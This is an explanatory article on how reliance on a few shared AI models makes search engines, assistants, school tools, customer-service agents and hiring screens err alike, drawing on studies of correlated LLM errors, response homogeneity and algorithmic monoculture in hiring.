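# Correlated errors when search, encyclopedias, schools and customer service rely on the same few AI models

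## Why it matters whether sources make the same mistakes

Two sources make correlated errors when they are wrong on the same questions, and in the same way, more often than chance would produce. Two newspapers do this when they print the same faulty agency report. The idea is old in statistics and voting theory, but it now matters in practice for AI because search engines, chat assistants, school software and customer-service systems use foundation models to write many of their answers. These are large AI models that a company trains once on very broad data and that it or its customers then build into many products. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so products with different names and owners often run on the same ones, and a mistake in one model can appear in several products at once.

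How much this matters depends on how few the models really are, and on what people lose when supposedly separate sources fail together.

### Whose models stand behind which channels

Chat assistants are the easiest channel to measure. OpenAI's ChatGPT, the Chinese assistant DeepSeek and Google's Gemini accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). ChatGPT's share depends on the measure. It had 46.4% of the market by users at the end of May, compared with 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Anthropic's Claude, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). It had 56.6% of visits to the seven largest assistants' websites in October, compared with 24.7% for Gemini and 11.7% for Claude, according to the marketing firm Momentic's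 *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). It had 76.85% of clicks from chatbots to other websites in April, compared with 9% for Gemini, according to Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026).

Google uses its own model, Gemini, in Search, where AI-written summaries called AI Overviews appear above the ordinary results. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* lists Gmail, Android and Chrome as other products that include Gemini. Smaller rivals use other companies' models. Yahoo (2026) chose Claude as the main model for its answer engine, Scout, which takes web results from a Microsoft Bing service. Even Apple relies on Google's model. Google (2026) and Apple jointly announced in January that Gemini would underlie Apple's next foundation models, and in June Apple unveiled a version of its voice assistant Siri rebuilt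 on a custom Gemini model, as The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026) reported.

The school tools draw on the same suppliers. MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for teachers and pupils, has over 6 million users, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* names OpenAI's GPT, Claude and Gemini "among others". The tutoring charity Khan Academy lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the companies behind its AI features. Gemini powers the features added to its tutor, Khanmigo, for the 2026 school year, according to Google's *Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms*. Brisk Teaching's *Data Subprocessors* names OpenAI and Anthropic.

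Customer service looks much the same, with one partial exception. Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform for building automated service agents. Salesforce's *Supported Models* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and NVIDIA, and the default is a mix that includes OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its competitor Zendesk uses models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon alongside openly available ones, and shifts traffic to another supplier when one has problems (Pratapani, *How Zendesk ensures you always get the best LLM for the job*). The partial exception is Fin, a customer-service agent with more than 30,000 client companies, which Salesforce bought in September (Salesforce, 2026). Fin runs on its own models, but its makers started from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and would not tell VentureBeat which. They also remain "very heavy customers of Anthropic",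 according to Fin's *The age of vertical models is here*.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear in nearly every list, but the lists show only whose models a product may use, not which model wrote a given answer. MagicSchool and Zendesk both choose a model for each task and keep testing new ones, so the share of work each model does changes, and neither company publishes it. Figures on business purchases also have limits, since they come largely from investors and vendors. A survey by the venture-capital firm a16z puts OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56%. Yet among businesses that use the expense software Ramp, slightly more paid Anthropic (34.4%) than OpenAI (32.3%) in April 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). These can both be true, because the first figure measures spending and the second counts customers,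 but neither covers all businesses. Buyers also don't always know which model they have bought, because an invoice for a finished application need not name the model inside. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, estimates that more than half of companies' AI spending in 2025 went to applications.

There is also evidence that concentration is falling. Economists measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A single supplier scores 10,000, two equal suppliers 5,000 and five equal suppliers 2,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), an analysis of model prices, finds that the index for language-model services fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, or from roughly two equal suppliers to roughly five. Chat assistants are more concentrated, with an index of about 3,970 based on October shares of website visits, equivalent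 to about two and a half equal suppliers. The share of businesses in Ramp's data that pay both OpenAI and Anthropic has also doubled in a year, from 8% to 16%, according to *Anthropic's breakout month*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian. "A few models" is therefore a fair description if it means roughly three to five companies with several models each, though the number has been rising.

### Five sources, or one source five times

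Suppose a person asks five sources a yes-or-no question, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together. Each source is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. The majority answer will then be right about 94% of the time, which is the sum of the chances that exactly three sources are right (20.48%), exactly four (40.96%) and all five (32.77%). The chance that all five are wrong is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 0.03%, which is about one question in 3,000.

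This is a small case of a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter on a yes-or-no question is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. Much of people's trust in a second opinion rests on this logic.

If all five sources instead pass on the answer of one model, which is also right 80% of the time, the majority is right 80% of the time and all five are wrong 20% of the time. Real sources will usually fall somewhere between full independence and this case. The middle row of the table shows what happens if the five repeat one model's answer on a random half of all questions and work independently on the other half.

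| How the five sources work | Majority is right | All five are wrong | Answer is right, given that all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 94% | 0.03% | 99.9% |
| Sharing one model's answer on half of all questions | 87% | 10% | 85% |
| Sharing one model's answer on every question | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The majority's accuracy falls fairly gradually from row to row, but the value of agreement falls sharply. Agreement among five independent sources is nearly conclusive. If the five share a model half the time, their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than any one of them alone. A person who cannot tell that the sources share a model will treat both cases the same way.

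If two independent sources are each wrong on 20% of questions, both are wrong on 4%. If each question has four equally tempting wrong answers, the sources give the same wrong answer on only 1%. On the other 3% their answers differ, which warns the person that at least one is wrong. Correlated errors remove this warning, which is why the definition includes the words "in the same way".

### What ten sources are worth

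Statisticians have a formula for how much a set of overlapping sources is really worth. Let n be the number of sources and r the correlation between the errors of any two of them, where r is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two sources are always wrong together. The effective number of independent sources, meaning how many fully independent sources would be as informative as the given set, is

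n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

To derive the effective number of sources, we score each source 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, then average the scores. With n independent sources, the variance of that average (a measure of how much it varies by chance) is v/n, where v is the variance of a single source. If every pair of sources has correlation r, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is the number of independent sources that would give the same variance.

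Ten sources whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98. As the number of sources grows, the figure approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 it stays below 2 however many are added. Even at r = 0.1, ten sources are equivalent to only 5.3 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies, using a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent voters, and adding more models with the same correlation would raise that to at most about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

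The formula assumes that every pair of sources is about equally correlated, though in Kohli's data a method without that assumption gave almost the same result. A more important limit is that it averages over questions. Five sources could be independent on everyday matters but identical on one sensitive topic, and their effective number would still be high.

### Three routes to a shared error

Two sources can make the same mistake because they run on the same model. A pupil might get an answer from a school tool that runs on Claude, and a parent might check it on Yahoo Scout, which also runs on Claude. Even then, their errors may not always match. The two products may use different versions of the model, word the request differently or give the model different documents, as MagicSchool does when it adds curriculum guidance. One model can also answer the same question differently on different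 occasions. Five sources all passing on exactly the same answer is therefore an extreme case.

Different models can share a mistake because their makers trained them on the same data. If a false claim is common on the web and several companies train on large collections of web text, each company's model may pick it up, even if the companies have no contact. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives overlapping training data as one reason to doubt that separate algorithms err independently. Fin's model is a mixed case because its makers did further training on a model that another developer had already trained.

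The last way sources can come to share errors is through retrieval, in which a product fetches web pages or documents when a question is asked so that the model can draw on them. Yahoo Scout gets web results from Bing's service. Another product that buys the same service may give the same pages to a very different model, and if the top page is wrong, both answers may be wrong. Switching models does little to prevent this kind of error, and switching search providers does little about errors that came from the training data.

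### Who loses when sources fail together

If a source is right 80% of the time, a person who asks only that source is misled on one question in five, whether or not other sources would have made the same mistake. Correlated errors harm people who cross-check, because a second source may repeat the first one's mistake and leave them more confident in it.

Shared mistakes also affect a society in which nobody cross-checks. In a town of 1,000 people, with 200 relying on each of the five sources, an average of 200 people will have the wrong answer to a question, whether the sources are independent or share one model. With independent sources, at least one group nearly always has the right answer and can argue for it. With a shared model, the whole town is right on four questions out of five and wrong on the fifth, so nobody has the right answer to argue for. *What happens when everyone asks the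 same consultant?* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the related point that as a handful of models replaces many separate advisers, people lose the independent source they could use to check a claim.

Hedden and Raghavan show how a shared error can last. In their model, people choose one after another between two options of unknown quality, each taking whichever has done better so far. If everyone sees the same record, an early run of bad luck can lead them all to drop the better option for good. Groups that each keep their own record identify the better option more often over a long enough period. Hedden and Raghavan add that a few people who ignore the record, or who have different tastes, can be enough to stop everyone from abandoning the better option.

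A shared model can still be the better option if it is accurate enough. One that is right 95% of the time slightly beats the majority vote of five independent sources that are each right 80% of the time. It beats any one of them by fifteen points, so people who would have asked only one source are better off. If the five sources all give the same answer on half of all questions, the shared model needs to be right only a little more than 87% of the time to beat their vote. People also make the same mistakes as each other, Hedden and Raghavan point out, because they share a culture, biases and information. In Kohli's tests, the best single model matched or beat the vote of all nine, though the only way to learn which model is best is to check the answers.

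How this trade-off comes out in hiring, search, schools and other settings is an empirical question that depends on how accurate the shared model is and how independent the alternatives would really have been. But improving the model does not remove the risk that everyone is wrong at once. If the whole town relies on a model that is right 95% of the time, an average of 50 people are mistaken per question, compared with 200 if they rely on five independent sources that are each right 80% of the time. With the shared model, however, all 1,000 people are mistaken together on one question in twenty, compared with about one in 3,000 with the five sources.

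## The same wrong answers from different companies' models

A person who checks one company's assistant against another's assumes that the two make different mistakes. Multiple-choice tests can show whether that is true, because they record which wrong answer each model picked. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models, using data from two public leaderboards. Stanford University's leaderboard covered models from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on questions from abstract algebra to US foreign policy. The other, from Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models, used harder questions.

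For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues looked only at the questions both got wrong. The error agreement rate is the share of those questions on which the two picked the same wrong answer. Agreement on all questions would be misleading, since two excellent models agree mostly because both are right.

| | Stanford | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
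| Options per question | 4 | usually 10 |
| Error agreement rate if models guessed at random | 33% | 13% |
| Average error agreement rate found | 60% | 42% |
| Pairs that agreed more than random guessing predicts | 97.5% | 100% |

The error agreement rate doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, which matters just as much to someone comparing two answers. Other figures from Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this for an average pair from different companies on the Stanford questions. Such a pair gives the same answer on 69% of all questions, and on 24% of the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. If e is the share of questions that at least one gets wrong, the pair agrees on all the others and on 24% of e, so 1 − e + 0.24e = 0.69, and e is about 41%.

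The pair therefore gives the same wrong answer on about 10% of all questions (24% of 41%). These are three fifths of the questions both models get wrong, so both are wrong on about 16% of all questions. Each model is wrong on about 29%. So when one model is wrong, a model from another company gives the same wrong answer about a third of the time. If the errors were independent and the three wrong options equally likely to be chosen, this would happen about a tenth of the time. The second model's answer still differs in most cases where the first is wrong, but comparing the two misses far more errors than checking against an independent source would.

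### Which models err alike

Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how the agreement rate varies with each feature of a pair of models when the other features are held fixed. Two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by 2 percentage points in the Stanford data and 7 in the Hugging Face data. Models with the same architecture, the basic design of the network, agreed about 8 points more in the Hugging Face data. The Stanford data did not include architectures because many of its models are proprietary. Models of similar size also agreed more.

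Accuracy mattered most on the Stanford data. When two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, or better than roughly five models in six, their agreement rate was about 14 points higher, even if they came from different companies. On the Hugging Face data, it was about 5 points higher. This makes it harder to choose models that are both accurate and independent, because the models people most want to use also have the most overlap in their errors.

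On the Stanford data, choosing a second model from another company made little difference on average, because models from different companies already gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions both got wrong. These figures are associations, and the features explain only 61% of the variation between pairs of models on Stanford and 34% on Hugging Face. The architecture label is also imprecise. Hugging Face lists the Falcon 3 and DeepSeek models as having the design of Meta's Llama, although other developers made them. Many other entries are hobbyists' modifications of a single Qwen model from Alibaba. Some of the "same architecture" effect therefore probably comes from models being derived from the same original.

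Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the business software company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Stanford questions, or roughly 3,090. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these, differing on about four. Two Llama models from Meta, one of which builds on the other, agreed on only 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the Google and Writer models. The two most likely share an origin, but a customer of both companies would have had no way to know this and would have found almost no disagreement to act on.

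Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured similarity differently in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their score is based on agreement across all questions, minus the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum. The score also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. If one model puts 51% on option A and 49% on option B, and another puts 49% on A and 51% on B, the score treats them as nearly identical even though their top answers differ. Kim and colleagues count only the top answer, which suits a user who sees only that answer.

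Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of having one model grade another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy.

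Nearly all the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and several generations have replaced them since. If the link between accuracy and shared errors has held, today's models should agree on more of their remaining mistakes, but that is an extrapolation. Kohli's 2026 test, in which nine models were equivalent to about two independent voters, suggests the problem persists.

### How much agreement should one expect?

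Random guessing is a weak standard of comparison because people who write multiple-choice tests try to make some wrong answers tempting. Suppose that three quarters of the mistakes on a typical four-option question fall on one tempting answer, and the rest split evenly between the other two. When two models with nothing in common were both wrong, they would then pick the same answer 59% of the time (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²), almost exactly the Stanford average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and that more accurate models may prefer those.

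Question difficulty has a similar effect on how often two models are wrong together. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and each of two models gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Both models score 70% overall. Even if neither model influenced the other, both would be wrong on 13% of questions, the average of 1% on the easy half and 25% on the hard half. Multiplying their overall error rates would give only 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

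Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) accounted for this objection in their measurements in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Garg also co-wrote the paper by Kim and colleagues. The new study used the same two leaderboards and applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. It treated every answer option as a separate item, so that the estimates could reflect how tempting particular wrong answers are. After these adjustments, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

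This doesn't settle the matter, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the same models' answers. If every model in the sample gets a question wrong because they all learned the same false claim, the method will count the question as hard and find no excess agreement. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models. When they analysed only those models, which presumably have much in common, the errors looked nearly unrelated. As they added other companies' models, the OpenAI models began to look alike, because the added models correctly answered some of the questions that all the OpenAI models had missed. Jo and colleagues also prove that, in general, a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

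In the Hugging Face data, the models fell into two groups that matched their developers and model families, not differences in subject strengths. Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the similarity there is real. But in the Stanford data, a single score for general ability described the models well, which fits two opposite explanations. The models may err independently once difficulty is taken into account, or they may all be too similar for differences to show.

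A person who gets a wrong answer from one assistant and asks a second will get the same wrong answer a third of the time, whether the cause is shared training data or a tempting mistake. But the cause matters for judging what society loses when a few models replace many sources. If a question is hard for everyone, the textbook or the pharmacist might have made the same mistake, and the old mix of sources was less independent than it seemed. Neither leaderboard includes answers from people, so these studies can't show how much more often models share errors than people do.

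### Questions without a right answer

Many of the requests people make to AI assistants have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, and each model answered each request 50 times. They compared the answers using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. A similarity of 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction, and texts on unrelated subjects score near 0.

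When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the answers sometimes shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising". Jiang and colleagues also pooled 25 models' answers to each request. The 50 most similar answers came from about eight different models on average. In their best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, most models answered that time is a river, and a smaller group answered that it is a weaver.

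Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, raise the same objection that Jo and colleagues raise about multiple-choice tests. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of answers to different requests, which score about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a subject, a language and a rough length even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median scores for these pairs were 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above the 0.8 mark.

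The effect is smaller by this tougher standard, but it remains. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of answer pairs scored above 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But that figure measures repetition within one model. The evidence that different models resemble each other is weaker, because the lowest average between two models, 0.71, is about what two answers with different ideas score. One version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that the comparison with unrelated requests only gives a sense of scale.

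Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time experiment with 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of 750 answers, 80.5% used the river, and no other image appeared in more than 18.4%. Of the answers from 43 models in the original study, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% the weaver. So the description of two groups was wrong, but the answers did concentrate heavily on one idea. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it is a favourable example for the hivemind claim.

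It is not known whether people would do any better. People have compared time to a river since at least the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people through a crowdsourcing service, but dropped the results because they suspected that AI had written most of them. When their prompt told a model to avoid clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

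A stock metaphor does little harm. Getting the same answers to open-ended questions matters more when people ask for advice or facts, because a missing alternative can change what they do. The section on search covers the variety of factual claims.

### Advice that leans the same way

Advice can't be checked against an answer key, but an experimenter can ask about the same choice in two ways and see whether the recommendation changes. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo did this with climate policy. In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. In the other version, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it. A chatbot that advised against introducing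 the pause also advised against repealing it.

The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. Each version appeared once as a new plan and once as an existing one, for a total of 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in their answers. Two newer models, from 2026, showed the same pattern.

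This is better evidence of a shared bias than the metaphors are, because the trade-off stays the same while the advice changes. A second chatbot would probably have given the same recommendation. Still, some preference for existing policy is reasonable, since repealing a rule has downsides that the percentage in the question leaves out. The researchers also found no clear sign of the bias in recipe suggestions or advice on home heating. Another AI model sorted the 28,800 replies into categories, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

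People facing moral dilemmas often prefer doing nothing to taking action. Research covered in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* found the same bias in AI models, in a stronger form. Unlike people's answers, the models' answers also depended on whether a question was framed around "yes" or "no". Both patterns appeared across different models, so their shared bias on this kind of question doesn't seem to come only from copying human caution.

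### Where the sameness enters

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but doesn't reliably follow requests. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and good answers, and later stages reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Companies do their own tuning but draw on much of the same public text for pretraining, so it matters which stage leads their models to give the same wrong answers.

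*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, a model's answers to the same request were already very similar straight after instruction tuning. The later stages, which many researchers have blamed for this uniformity, added only a little. The requests that produced the most uniform answers were nearly the same from one stage to the next.

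That left open whether instruction tuning creates the sameness or brings out something already there. Fortier and colleagues tuned the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The examples included none of the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and none of the images the model later favoured. The model still developed a preferred image for four of the five topics. The format of the examples had been enough to bring out preferences that were not in them.

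They then added a single metaphor for each topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1% to 12%. When it compared time to a sandwich, or another topic to another food, the model kept using its old favourites. It began using the food image for time only after five to seven repetitions of the example. This suggests that instruction tuning strengthens existing preferences far more easily than it creates new ones.

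The last test used base models with no tuning. Given a plain opening to complete, Llama 3.1 produced varied metaphors for time. When Fortier and colleagues put the words "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as an assistant might, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same prompt, base models from two other developers, OLMo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of cases. All three most often called doubt a shadow and language a bridge, but they differed on nostalgia and on hope, for which their most common metaphors were a light, a candle and a lighthouse. Pretraining seems to give models from different developers strong preferences that match on some subjects and differ on others.

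If factual errors behave in the same way, a company that trains another developer's model further, as the makers of Fin did, will probably keep many of the original's mistakes. But Fortier and colleagues studied only metaphors on five topics, and did their tuning experiments on one small model with far fewer examples than a commercial developer would use. They also didn't trace the preferences back to particular texts. In a preliminary check, how often an image appeared in the pretraining data did not by itself predict which one a model would favour. Jiang and colleagues suggest that different companies' models may also be alike because the companies share data suppliers or train on text that earlier models wrote, but the leading developers don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to test either explanation.

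## Hiring: the case on which the theory of algorithmic monoculture was built

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, and polyculture when they use different ones. The terms come from farming, where one disease can wipe out a field sown with a single crop. Most of the theory concerns hiring, because a few vendors screen applicants for many employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. In a June 2026 survey of 1,500 US hiring managers by Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé tools, 58% said they used AI to screen applications, up from 35% a year earlier, according to *Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a post on the blog elmerdata.

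### How a better tool can lead to worse hires

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether a more accurate algorithm still improves hiring once every firm uses it. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither can see that value, so each relies on a ranking that may contain mistakes. A firm can use its own evaluator, whose mistakes are unrelated to the other firm's, or a shared algorithm that is more accurate but gives the same ranking to both firms if they both use it. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available.

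Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 4 and 0. A private tool ranks them correctly half the time and the shared tool 55% of the time. Otherwise, each tool ranks them at random, so the candidate in any position is worth 4.67 on average. The firm that hires first therefore gets 7.33 on average with a private tool (half of 10 plus half of 4.67) and 7.6 with the shared one.

The difference comes from the later hire. If both firms share a tool, the firm that hires later gets the candidate the tool ranks second, worth 4.3 on average (55% of 4 plus 45% of 4.67). If both use private tools, it hires from a fresh ranking. Two thirds of the time, its rival has already taken the best candidate, and the later hire is worth no more than 3 on average. When the rival has hired someone else, the fresh ranking usually puts the best candidate first, and the later hire is worth 7.5 or 8.5 on average. Overall,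 the later hire is worth 4.67. The two hires together are worth 11.9 when both firms share and 12.0 when both use private tools.

Each firm has an equal chance of hiring first, so its expected result is the average over the two positions:

| | Other firm uses its private tool | Other firm uses the shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private tool | 6.00 | 5.92 |
| Firm uses the shared tool | 6.20 | 5.95 |

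Each firm does better with the shared tool whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with 5.95 instead of the 6.00 it would get if both used private tools. The total is highest, about 12.12, when only one firm uses the shared tool, but this doesn't last because the other firm would gain by switching.

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in traffic, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer. Their theorem covers any method of producing imperfect rankings that meets two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the person ranked first in either must still be better on average than the person ranked second. Second, a firm that hires later must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves better people behind. Under these conditions, however accurate the private evaluators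 are, there is a more accurate shared algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would hire better people if neither used it.

The proof depends on a tipping point in the algorithm's accuracy. Suppose a firm's rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as the firm's own evaluator, the firm does better with its own evaluator, because that gives it an independent opinion. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm does better to use it too. At some accuracy in between, the two choices are equally good, so a firm that shares the algorithm with its rival does only as well as it would with its own evaluator. It would do better still if the rival also used its own evaluator, which is less accurate than the algorithm. Both firms would therefore be better off if neither used the algorithm. But if the algorithm is slightly more accurate than at the tipping point,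 both firms choose it, and both do worse than if neither had.

In the example, the tipping point comes when the shared tool is right about 54.2% of the time. Once it is right more than 57.1% of the time, sharing gives a higher total than two private tools. The paradox therefore occurs only within a range of about three percentage points, and the loss is never much more than 1%. The theorem shows that such a range exists, but not that real hiring tools fall within it.

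### The same people rejected everywhere

When two firms each hire one of three candidates, the best candidate is left without a job 15% of the time if the firms share a tool, compared with 8% if each uses its own. A candidate whom the shared tool wrongly ranks last is rejected by both firms.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman object to monoculture because it can cause this kind of exclusion. An applicant rejected by one firm's algorithm can normally try another firm, but if every firm uses that algorithm, the same quirk may count against the applicant everywhere. They think this is wrong even if the people shut out don't belong to any particular social group.

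*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term outcome homogenisation for cases where the same person receives the same result, such as a rejection, from supposedly separate decision-makers. A systemic failure occurs when all of them fail someone. The paper measures homogenisation by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that independent decisions would produce. If two systems each fail 10% of people, independent decisions would leave 1% of people failed by both. If 4% are actually failed by both, the score is 4.

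*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) explains why error rates alone don't show whether the same people are rejected everywhere. If three companies each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates, each company's error rate is 20%. If all three reject the same two, those two get no job offers. If no candidate is rejected by more than one company, all ten get at least two offers.

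Toups and colleagues then examined commercial AI services from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which recognise emotions in faces, spoken commands or the tone of a text. On one set of face images, three services were wrong on 15.6%, 31.6% and 32.3% of images. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on about 1.6% of images, but they were all wrong on 6.6%. All the datasets showed more shared errors than independence would predict. Improvements to a service did little for the people whom every service failed. Their cases made up 27% of the mistakes that an improving service could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct.

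Toups and colleagues' baseline assumes that models err independently and ignores that some images are harder than others, a problem that also complicates comparisons of language models' errors. They left difficulty out on purpose, because what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another. They also compared AI models with dermatologists on images of skin disease, and the dermatologists were right or wrong together even more often than the models. So replacing human judges with a few models does not always make errors more alike.

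Sharing a component doesn't always make systems fail the same people. In their 2022 experiments, Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed more of the same people. Systems built on the same foundation model gave mixed results, which depended on how developers adapted it. Training only a small final layer on top of the unchanged model led to more shared failures than retraining the whole model.

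Kim and colleagues, who measured error agreement between language models on multiple-choice tests, also simulated a job market. They had 20 models rate how well 60 real résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. In one test, 20 firms with the same vacancy each used a different model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked applicants independently at random. Five or six independent random rankings would have excluded about as many applicants as the 20 models did.

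But random ranking is a low baseline, because some résumés are a poor fit for a given job and competent human recruiters working independently would also reject many of the same people. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some exclusion may be acceptable for this reason, and the 20% includes both sensible and mistaken rejections.

### What one vendor's records show

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues presented *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. It is the first study to follow the same applicants through one vendor's algorithms at many real employers. The vendor, pymetrics, gave the researchers records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

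Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model on the games of at least 50 people already doing that job, and the model recommends or rejects each applicant. On average, the models reject about 42% of applications. Employers make the final decision, but Bommasani and colleagues think rejected applicants are very unlikely to reach a human recruiter. Applicants can play the games only once every 330 days, so a bad session can count against them in every application for most of a year.

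Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with the roughly 3% expected if each application had an independent 42% chance of rejection. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none, compared with well under 1% if the decisions had been independent. Some of the overlap in rejections arose because the vendor used 42 of its models at more than one company, so an applicant to two companies that shared a model could get exactly the same score at both. But few people applied to such pairs of companies, and most of the overlap came from different models that weighed the same games in similar ways.

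Bommasani and colleagues then had pymetrics score 939 applicants with all 495 models it could apply to them. No applicant was rejected by every model, and the least successful still got 52 recommendations. The researchers also simulated people applying to more jobs than they really had, but only to jobs that shared some applicants. These people needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

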